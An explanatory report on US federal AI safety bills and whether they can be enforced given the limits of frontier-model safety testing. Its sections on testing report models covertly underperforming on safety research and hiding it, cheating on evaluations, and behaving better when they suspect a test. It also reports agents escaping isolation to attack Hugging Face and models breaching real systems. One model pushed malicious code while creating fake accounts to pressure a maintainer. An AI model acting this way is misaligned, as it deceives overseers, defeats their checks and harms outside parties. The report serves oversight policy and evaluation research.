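# Federal AI safety bills in the United States and whether they can be enforced without reliable tests of model safety

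## How a federal bill becomes an enforceable safety rule

Several bills before the United States Congress would regulate the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, known as frontier models. Some would require those companies to publish safety plans or hire government-licensed auditors. Others would require them to get approval before releasing a model, or let an official order them to stop. As of December 5, 2026, Congress has enacted no comprehensive AI safety statute.

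A government can enforce a rule only if someone can tell when a company has broken it, and nobody can yet measure whether a frontier model is safe. A test may reveal a dangerous ability, but a model that passes may still be dangerous. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that favors private verification of AI, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that the technology is hard to measure and outpaces any law. Each bill's drafters therefore have to decide what inspectors will examine, who the inspectors will be and what evidence will hold up in court.

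### From draft to penalty

A federal bill often begins as a discussion draft, which its sponsors circulate for comment before introducing the bill. In June 2026, FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* covered a draft of nearly 270 pages from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Seven weeks later, the two introduced its core provisions on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, called that speed astounding for AI legislation.

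After a bill is introduced, it gets a number and goes to committee. LegiScan's entry for the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925 and shows that it went to two House committees on July 23: Energy and Commerce, and Science, Space and Technology. Most bills get no further. Those that do usually go through a markup, a session in which committee members propose amendments and vote.

At a markup on June 25, the House Science Committee voted unanimously to advance a bill that would write the government's AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Members did not settle how much money the office would get or how many technical experts it could hire. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, proposed raising the authorized budget from $20 million a year to $100 million,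 but withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody could yet say how much the office needed.

A bill that leaves committee must pass the House and the Senate in identical form. Passing the Senate usually takes 60 of 100 votes, because that many are needed to end debate. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

A signed statute often leaves the details to an agency. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency normally publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, and issues a final rule with its reasons. This can take years. Some statutes also delay when their provisions take effect. Under the SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, most measures would wait 18 months. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, called this delay the draft's biggest problem, given how fast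 AI is advancing.

Once a rule is in force, the agency has to check whether companies obey it, by reading their reports, questioning staff, sending auditors or examining the models. If it finds a violation, it can seek a fine or an order, but it must show what the company did wrong. The company can contest the penalty in court, and often the rule itself. Judges ask whether Congress gave the agency the power it used, and whether the agency had evidence and gave sensible reasons.

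Congress can pass a bill that forbids "unacceptable risk" without knowing how to test for it, but the agency writing the rule must say which result on which test counts as a violation. Someone must then run the test during inspections, and the company's lawyers may challenge the result in court. An emergency order to halt a model leaves little time between these stages, because the official needs persuasive evidence about that model on the day of the order.

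### Process duties and outcome standards

The kind of duty a law creates determines how much the law depends on testing. A process duty requires a company to do or document something. For example, a statute might require every frontier developer to publish a safety framework, its written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, by March 1. An inspector could check compliance the next day by looking for the framework online. An outcome standard requires a company to achieve a result, such as keeping the yearly chance of its model causing an incident with more than 50 deaths below one in a million. To prove a violation before anyone died, the agency would need a trustworthy estimate of that chance, which no existing test provides.

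This helps to explain why process duties have spread furthest. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found signs of a consensus that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks. But a company can meet a duty to publish by releasing a poor plan on time. A statute can also require the company to follow its plan, which gives auditors and courts a definite standard for judging its conduct, but the company still chooses how demanding the plan is. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organizations objected to that arrangement and asked for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits.

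Car safety is the usual model for standards of that kind. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts AI testing with the method of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which runs cars with dummies inside into walls, publishes the data and prescribes national standards. A regulator needs a test like this before it can set an outcome standard, and AI evaluators have no equivalent. A crash is a well-understood event that engineers can repeat, and the car does not behave differently because it is in a laboratory.

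An agency could substitute something it can measure, for example by forbidding the release of any model that completes a particular simulated cyberattack with its safeguards switched on. Inspectors could enforce that rule, but a model could pass this one test and still be dangerous in ways the test doesn't measure. Much of the disagreement over the bills is about whether such tests are good enough to justify blocking a product.

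### Which models the bills cover

A statute has to define whom it binds before any duty can apply. Most of the bills define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and a frontier developer as a company that has trained one or begun to. Some add tiers by revenue or spending, so that the heaviest duties fall on the largest companies. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had already used the same computing threshold to trigger reporting to the government, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

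For a standard language model, engineers estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) active for each piece of text, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The factor of six covers about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with one trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the 10^26 threshold. An inspector can also estimate the total from the hardware. Twenty thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, reach 10^26 operations in about 145 days.

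The compute threshold appeals to legislators because a company can tell before training starts whether it will cross the line, most small developers never come near it, and larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. But it is a crude measure of danger. Better methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations each year, and a developer can train a cheap model on the outputs of an expensive one. A small model built for biology may be more useful to someone designing a pathogen than a large chatbot. IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that performance also increasingly depends on scaffolding, the software and tools added around a model after training. Legislators can sensibly use the threshold to decide who must file a safety plan, but crossing it would be weak evidence in court that a particular model was too dangerous to release.

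### CAISI

Most proposals give a central role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set up the center in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and turned its work toward national security and foreign models. By October 2026 its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though many people still write CAISI.

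Congress has never formally authorized the office, and it has no regulatory powers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations focused on cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that neither the federal government nor the AI companies had a legal duty to heed the office's findings. Earlier in the year, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI had apparently tested the technology only days before, but its results seem to have had little effect on the decision.

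CAISI is also still developing its evaluation methods. NIST is taking public comments until February 22, 2027, on CAISI's draft guide to evaluating uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a task.

The office is small. It had roughly thirty staff in May, according to stephenvantran (2026), a blogger citing Federal News Network, and has since lost some. For fiscal 2026 it has about $15 million, with up to $10 million from Congress and the rest from a federal technology fund, which lent it $10 million to cover two years. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than three times the staff and, by Transformer's figures, almost six times the funding. ABC News put the funding ratio at about eight to one, apparently because it counted only the $10 million from Congress.

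The White House asked for $27 million for CAISI for fiscal 2027. IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do the tasks the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan gave it, including $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards and $13.7 million to monitor the field and run tests. Those tasks do not include licensing auditors or ruling on releases, so the stronger bills would probably cost more. The June committee bill would authorize $20 million, which is less than the $26 million IFP estimates for even a minimal version of the office, and Congress could later choose to spend less than the authorized amount.

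CAISI's independence is also in doubt. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in. According to Transformer, the administration stopped the office from publishing its model assessments in June, although its website lists one of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that month. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would answer to the White House science director and the national cyber director. Supporters say the move could bring the office more influence and money. Critics fear that political appointees will soften its findings, and a company fighting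 a penalty could raise the same suspicion in court.

### Where the bills stand

The table lists the main bills and drafts aimed at frontier developers or at the office that would oversee them, as of December 5, 2026. The oldest is the Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025, which Biometric Update described in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* when the two senators unveiled it. The September entry is a draft by Senate negotiators, which Stan (2026) outlined in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

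| Bill | Sponsors | Status | Main instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Sens. Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Before the Senate since 2025 | Mandatory Energy Department testing before release |
| Great American AI Act | Reps. Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Licensed auditors, incident reports, limits on state laws |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Rep. Obernolte (R) | House Science Committee approved it, June 25, 2026 | Permanent legal footing for CAISI |
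| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Reps. Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and four others | In two House committees since July 23, 2026 | Licensed independent verification organizations |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Not yet introduced | Draft, September 2026 | Duty of care and power to block models |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Rep. Trahan (D) | New text, late 2026; Obernolte not a sponsor | Independent verification and power to block models |
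| MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff (D) | New in the Senate, about December 1, 2026 | License before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Discussion draft, about December 1, 2026 | Government safety standards and testers inside companies |

Until one of these bills passes, federal oversight of frontier developers depends mostly on executive action and voluntary promises. In September, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. His administration has not said how it will check whether they comply. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

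### The change of Congress in January 2027

All of the introduced bills will soon lapse unless they become law before the 119th Congress ends at noon on January 3, 2027. To continue, a sponsor must reintroduce the bill in the 120th Congress, where it gets a new number and starts over in committee. The Science Committee's unanimous vote on CAISI will then have no formal effect. The discussion drafts are less affected because nobody has introduced them. A short bill could still become law in December as part of a larger measure that Congress has to pass, but Congress would struggle to agree on a licensing system in four weeks.

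Democrats won the November midterm elections and, as Hashim and colleagues note, will retake Congress in January. The majority party chairs the committees and holds most of their seats, so Democrats will decide which AI bills get a hearing and a vote. Majority control can also affect individual amendments. At the June markup, Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, held back an amendment on data centers because, she said, the Republican majority had threatened to pull the bill if she offered it.

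The change favors Trahan, Beyer, Jacobs and Schiff, whose party will run the committees, while Obernolte will need Democratic chairs to take up his bills. Bills will still need Republican votes. Trump can veto them, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him in September as opposed to regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, and in early December only one of the three newest proposals, the SAFE AI Act, had a Republican sponsor.

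## What tests of AI models can and cannot show

Federal AI safety bills will depend on the few methods evaluators have for examining frontier models. These methods are good at finding dangerous abilities but poor at showing that a model has none. This is a problem for any law that makes release conditional on safety, because a developer would have to show that its model is not dangerous before releasing it.

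### How evaluators examine a model

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do at its best. The simplest evaluations are written exams in a subject such as virology. More realistic ones give the model tools and a long task. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers, services and vulnerabilities that experts arrange into a chain of attacks. The model starts with access to one part of the network and has to reach a target, and evaluators count the steps it completes.

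A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. An evaluator might give the model a programming task, leave the answers in a file it has no permission to use, and count how often it opens the file. Evaluators call this kind of trap a honeypot.

Tests of what a model can do (capability) and what it tends to do (propensity) need different conditions. To measure capability, evaluators try to get the strongest performance they can from the model, often with its safeguards off, because a determined attacker might do the same. To measure propensity, they try to reproduce ordinary use, because the result is of little value if the model would behave differently in actual use.

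In red-teaming, testers try to defeat a model's safeguards, for example by getting it to give weapons instructions it normally refuses. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks, attacks that work across many forbidden requests, against the best-defended systems. Red-teaming can prove that a safeguard is breakable but not that it is secure, because testers who fail to break it might succeed with more time or other methods.

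A safety case combines such results into a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. It breaks the main claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each, as engineers do for nuclear plants and railways. The simplest version is an inability argument, such as that a model cannot cause the harm that would follow from a serious cyberattack because it cannot carry one out. AISI published a template for that argument in November 2024. The evidence for it consists largely of tests that the model failed, so a developer needs a new argument once its models start to pass them.

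### Finding an ability and showing its absence

Some models have passed that point in offensive hacking. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network with stronger security than an earlier range and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI ran for comparison, failed every time.

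GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which is strong evidence of its ability. If its true success rate on this range were below about 78%, it would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time. The runs show that the model can find and carry out a long attack without human help, and the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore does not show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a well-defended company.

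GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or may have needed better tools, more time or different instructions. Elicitation means supplying these to bring out everything a model can do, and an evaluator can never be sure that it is complete.

Test results also depend on chance. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, an earlier AISI range with 32 steps. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. If a model succeeds 30% of the time, three attempts will all fail about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). An evaluator who made only three attempts might well have reported that Mythos Preview could not finish the range.

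Test results also depend on how much computing an AI agent can use on a task, which standard evaluations cap. AISI found that raising the cap changes the model's measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and how fast the field appears to be progressing. An attacker with more money than the evaluator may therefore be able to do more with the same model than the tests showed.

Results from the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 show how much a model's score can depend on the test's setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Suppose a safety rule applied to any model scoring above 80% on a test of dangerous skills. If the setup changed a model's score on that test by as much as it did here, from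 70% to 100%, the choice of setup would decide whether the rule applied, and a company contesting a penalty would raise this in its defense.

Grading challenges by difficulty does not reliably show a model's limits either. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a firm that tests models' hacking abilities, gives results for challenges on real software and hardware, sorted into four levels. The success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on Easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on Medium ones and from 17% to 39% on Hard ones. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels do not closely match what these models find difficult. Their failure at the Elite level is therefore weak evidence about how they would do on another task of that sort.

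A model may also do less than it can. OpenAI described a case in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). On matched coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when framed as capabilities research. It did not disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially no such gap. The tasks did not test dangerous abilities, but an evaluator who saw only the lower figure would have underestimated what the model could do by more than a third.

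Scores can also be too high. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer may get credit for a skill it never used, so evaluators have to read the records of what it did as well as the final score.

Test results are hard to reproduce because a second laboratory needs the same model version, tools, instructions, computing budget and grading rule. Governments are still working out common practice. An international network of AI measurement bodies met in Seoul in July to continue drafting it, according to AISI.

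### How many clean trials a safety claim needs

Suppose evaluators solve all these problems and a model behaves perfectly in every trial. Statistics still limit what they can conclude. If the model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

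(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small values of p, the left side is close to e^(−pn). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the solution is roughly:

p ≈ 3/n

If a model shows no failures in n independent tests, evaluators can be about 95% confident that its true failure rate under those test conditions is no higher than 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, the evaluators would have seen at least one failure at least 95% of the time.

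| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% (exact formula) |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

A developer can run 3 million short chat prompts without much trouble, but 3 million long agent tasks would cost $150 million at $50 each, the cost of the quickest Zero Energy run. At that scale, another AI model will usually grade the results. If the grader misses half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles.

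A model that fails only once in a million tasks will still fail about ten times a day if it handles 10 million tasks a day. Most of these failures will be harmless, but a law on catastrophic risk is meant to prevent the few that could kill people. To estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophe, an agency would need to know how often the model misbehaves, how often its safeguards fail to catch the misbehavior, and how often an uncaught failure leads to mass casualties. Laboratory tests can help estimate the first two rates, but there is very little data on the third.

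The rule of three also depends on assumptions that AI tests often break, including the assumption that trials are independent. Suppose an evaluator writes 30 scenarios and runs each 100 times, for 3,000 trials in all. Runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per scenario and r is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With m = 100 and r = 0.5, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 59 independent ones. The upper bound is then about 5%, roughly fifty times the 0.1% it would be if all 3,000 trials were independent.

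Another assumption is that the trials resemble real use. Suppose a fraction q of real tasks are of a kind that the evaluators never thought to test. In the worst case the model fails on all of them, so the bound becomes:

overall failure rate ≤ (1 − q) × 3/n + q

If q is 1%, then 3,000 trials without a failure support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1.1%. Running 3 million more trials of the same kind barely lowers that bound, because q does not depend on the number of trials. The problem is worse for misuse, because a low average failure rate across ordinary requests offers little protection against an attacker, who can search for one request that works and then repeat it.

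### When a model suspects a test

The bound also fails if the model acts differently in tests than in use. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. This recognition may appear in the model's written reasoning or only in its internal activity. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that it considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. The figure comes from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

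A model may identify a trial as a possible test without changing its behavior. If it does change its behavior, however, the results could show much less about real use. Suppose a model identifies 96% of 3,000 trials as possible tests and behaves perfectly in all of them. Only the other 120 trials show how it behaves when it does not suspect a test. If all 120 are clean, the upper bound on its failure rate in real use is 3/120, or 2.5%, instead of 0.1%.

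Developers have only begun to measure how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior. For Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, an investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of its behavior tests, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was linked to a concrete choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, pointed out that 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. Anthropic published little about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much, so outsiders cannot correct the test results for this effect.

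In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot where it could cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line reduced the share of runs in which the model cheated from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, reported the result for one honeypot and called it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated far less than other models across a wider set of honeypots, but it still cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. Its low rate of cheating in the honeypots may therefore partly reflect its ability to recognize them.

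*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, a paper by OpenAI researchers (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation had a large effect, which went in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was wrong. The gaps between evaluations and real use were largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

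These findings may be compatible, because the line in peralice's experiment both announced a test and strongly hinted at what it measured. But together they suggest that tests can make a model look either more or less safe than it is. A margin of safety would not correct for errors in both directions, so an agency would have to compare test results with records of real use for each model. Developers hold those records, so the agency would need legal authority to see them.

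Disguising tests better may help for a while. In April, AISI reported that an AI agent it had placed in a sandbox, an environment meant to be closed off from the outside, had worked out the organization's name despite the institute's initial precautions. The agent also inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. In June, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen from almost nothing to near American levels in a few months.

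### Safety cases and outside review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the fullest attempts at a safety case for frontier models. Its section on misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend, rests on eight main claims. Two of these are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The company supports the second claim with four lines of evidence, including its experience with earlier models and its direct tests of the new ones. It judges that some of this evidence makes such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely."

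Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they fail for different reasons. If two checks would each miss a misaligned model 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time. The figure stays near 20% if both checks fail for the same reason, such as the model recognizing every test. Anthropic lists as one limitation of its argument that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

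In October, the evaluation nonprofit METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. On this view, the safety argument gets weaker as models become more capable, even if nothing else changes.

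METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it but did neither. In November, after seeing extensive private data, METR published a second review, on the risks of AI doing AI research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold by then.

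An auditor's opinion depends heavily on what the developer lets the auditor see. There is no common standard yet for how much access an AI auditor needs or how much evidence justifies a favorable opinion. Bills that rely on licensed auditors would leave the licensing body to decide much of this.

### Tests that caused harm

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity abilities. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) noted that the models did this autonomously. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

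The incident gave OpenAI evidence of both capability and propensity. Its models could break into a real company, and they would go far outside their task for the sake of a score. But the test was not safely contained, and another company was harmed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar failures, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cyber evaluations from the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test connected to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases in a first search of about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth dated from January and came to light only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

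AISI had an incident of its own in July, while testing Claude Mythos 5. It had deliberately given the model internet access, to match the tools a real attacker would have. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI said the attempt caused no real-world harm.

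For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the evaluation in simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They advised evaluators to treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning states that nothing is real. Otherwise a developer could dismiss almost any bad result by claiming that the model knew it was in a test.

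AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by October 1 AISI had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs its tests, and was resuming most of the paused evaluations. Such precautions can make a test less informative, because a model without internet access may fail at an attack that it could carry out in the real world.

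A law requiring testing before release would lead to many more tests of this kind. Its drafters would need to set containment rules and decide who pays when a government-required test damages someone else's computers. They would also have to allow enough time for testing. Some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time before each release, while rising computing costs made the work harder.

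### The case for acting on imperfect tests

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group, reviewed each provision of OpenAI's June proposal for a federal AI law. Khan concluded that its most important duties, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, depend on methods and institutions that "do not yet exist." Researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of human control over AI or progress toward AI that improves itself, and Khan says the same of cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. There are also still few qualified auditors. The proposal would have CAISI develop the missing methods later, together with the companies it is supposed to evaluate.

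Most of the bills in Congress need the same measurements as the company blueprint Khan was writing about, though some differ from it in important ways. Definitions can also take years to settle. Khan noted that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, the government had still not decided which incidents companies must report.

The criticism applies to some legal duties and tests more than others. Khan considered duties to publish safety plans and protect whistleblowers fairly easy to put into law, because templates for both exist. Evaluators can already measure some cyber abilities well enough to act on the results, even without an agreed standard. Zero Energy separated two models that succeeded every time from one that never did. Tests of this kind can also show whether a new version of a model has gained an ability that its predecessor lacked.

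An imperfect test can still be very useful. Suppose one new model in ten has some dangerous ability. A test detects the ability in 80% of the models that have it and wrongly reports it in 5% of those that don't. If the test reports the ability, the chance that the model has it rises from 10% to 64%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to about 2.3%. An official would have good reason to demand stronger safeguards after the first result. The second result is reassuring, but a 2.3% chance is still far too high if the ability could cause a catastrophe.

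Companies already act on such evidence. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. After preliminary tests of Astra, OpenAI had not established that the model was at that level, but it concluded that it could not rule this out and scaled up its testing of safeguards and security controls. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also acted without a perfect test. After the Zero Energy results, it said that organizations must reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

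*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes an evidence dilemma. Governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for better tests may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report favors laws that produce evidence as they operate, by requiring companies to disclose how they manage risk and giving officials the means to check.

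A law's effect then depends largely on what it requires or allows when the evidence is missing. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could not block them, and a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline. Khan objected that this check would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded, and suggested a time-limited extension instead. An extension would give CAISI more time to test, but it would also let a slow or underfunded CAISI delay a model that may be harmless.

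## Early bills on standards and mandatory testing

Senators have proposed opposite approaches to the lack of reliable tests. A bill from John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, would have required the government to write testing standards before enforcing them. A bill from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would make developers take part in government testing right away and leave the permanent rules for later.

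### Standards before enforcement

Senator Thune introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (U.S. Senate, 2024), or S. 3312, in November 2023 with seven cosponsors, four of them Democrats. He said he wanted basic rules that would protect consumers while limiting government intervention. The Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the bill and sent it to the full Senate in December 2024.

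The bill classified AI systems by their use rather than their computing power. A system was "critical-impact" if someone used it, or meant to use it, to make or substantially shape decisions about criminal justice, the direct management of critical infrastructure such as power grids, or the biometric identification of people without their consent. The use also had to pose a significant risk to safety or violate constitutional rights. A frontier model, however capable, would not have qualified until someone put it to one of these uses, so the definition excluded a chatbot that could help someone design a pathogen. A much smaller model that controlled the valves at a water plant might have qualified.

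Most of the bill's duties fell on nongovernmental deployers, the organizations operating the systems. A police department that ran its own facial recognition system would not have had to assess it. The bill required developers to give deployers information about the training data, the model's structure and its known risks, but its fines applied only to deployers. A company that both built and operated a system would have had both sets of duties.

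The Thune bill required deployers, at least 30 days before putting a critical-impact system into use, to assess its risks and document how they had tested it. They then had 90 days from finishing the assessment to send the Commerce Department a report, so a company that finished exactly 30 days before release could have filed its report 60 days after release. The bill also barred the commerce secretary from keeping a system off the market because of anything in the report. Commerce could have enforced the duties to assess, document and report without any reliable test of model safety.

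The bill left Commerce to settle the harder question of what a system had to achieve, in standards it would write later. An advisory committee of up to 15 people from companies, universities, consumer groups, labor and elsewhere would review each proposed standard, and the public could comment. Commerce could also adopt a standard that a private body had already written. Each deployer would then certify to the government that its own system complied, but could not do so if reasonable care would have revealed that the certificate was false.

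This design closely follows federal car safety law, under which carmakers certify their own cars against government standards. Both the car law and the Thune bill require standards to be practicable and "stated in objective terms." In Chrysler v. Department of Transportation (1972), a federal appeals court interpreted that phrase in the car law to mean that a test must give the same result under the same conditions, and that whether a car passes must depend on instrument readings rather than human opinion. The court sent back a rule on automatic restraints because regulators had not described the crash-test dummy precisely enough.

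That requirement would be hard for AI tests to meet, because the same model's results can vary between runs and with the test's setup. Commerce could have made a standard objective by fixing the tools, the computing budget, the number of runs and the highest acceptable success rate. But attackers can choose their own tools and budget, so a system that met the standard could still have been dangerous.

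A violation could have brought a fine of up to $300,000 or twice the value of the AI product, whichever was greater. The bill gave no method for valuing a system that a company used only internally or sold by subscription. Before imposing a fine, Commerce had to notify the company and order it to fix the problem. If the violation was intentional, the secretary could also ban the company from deploying such systems, and the attorney general could ask a court to stop violations of the certification rules. But deployers did not have to disclose trade secrets or confidential business information, so Commerce might not have been able to check a certificate that depended on them.

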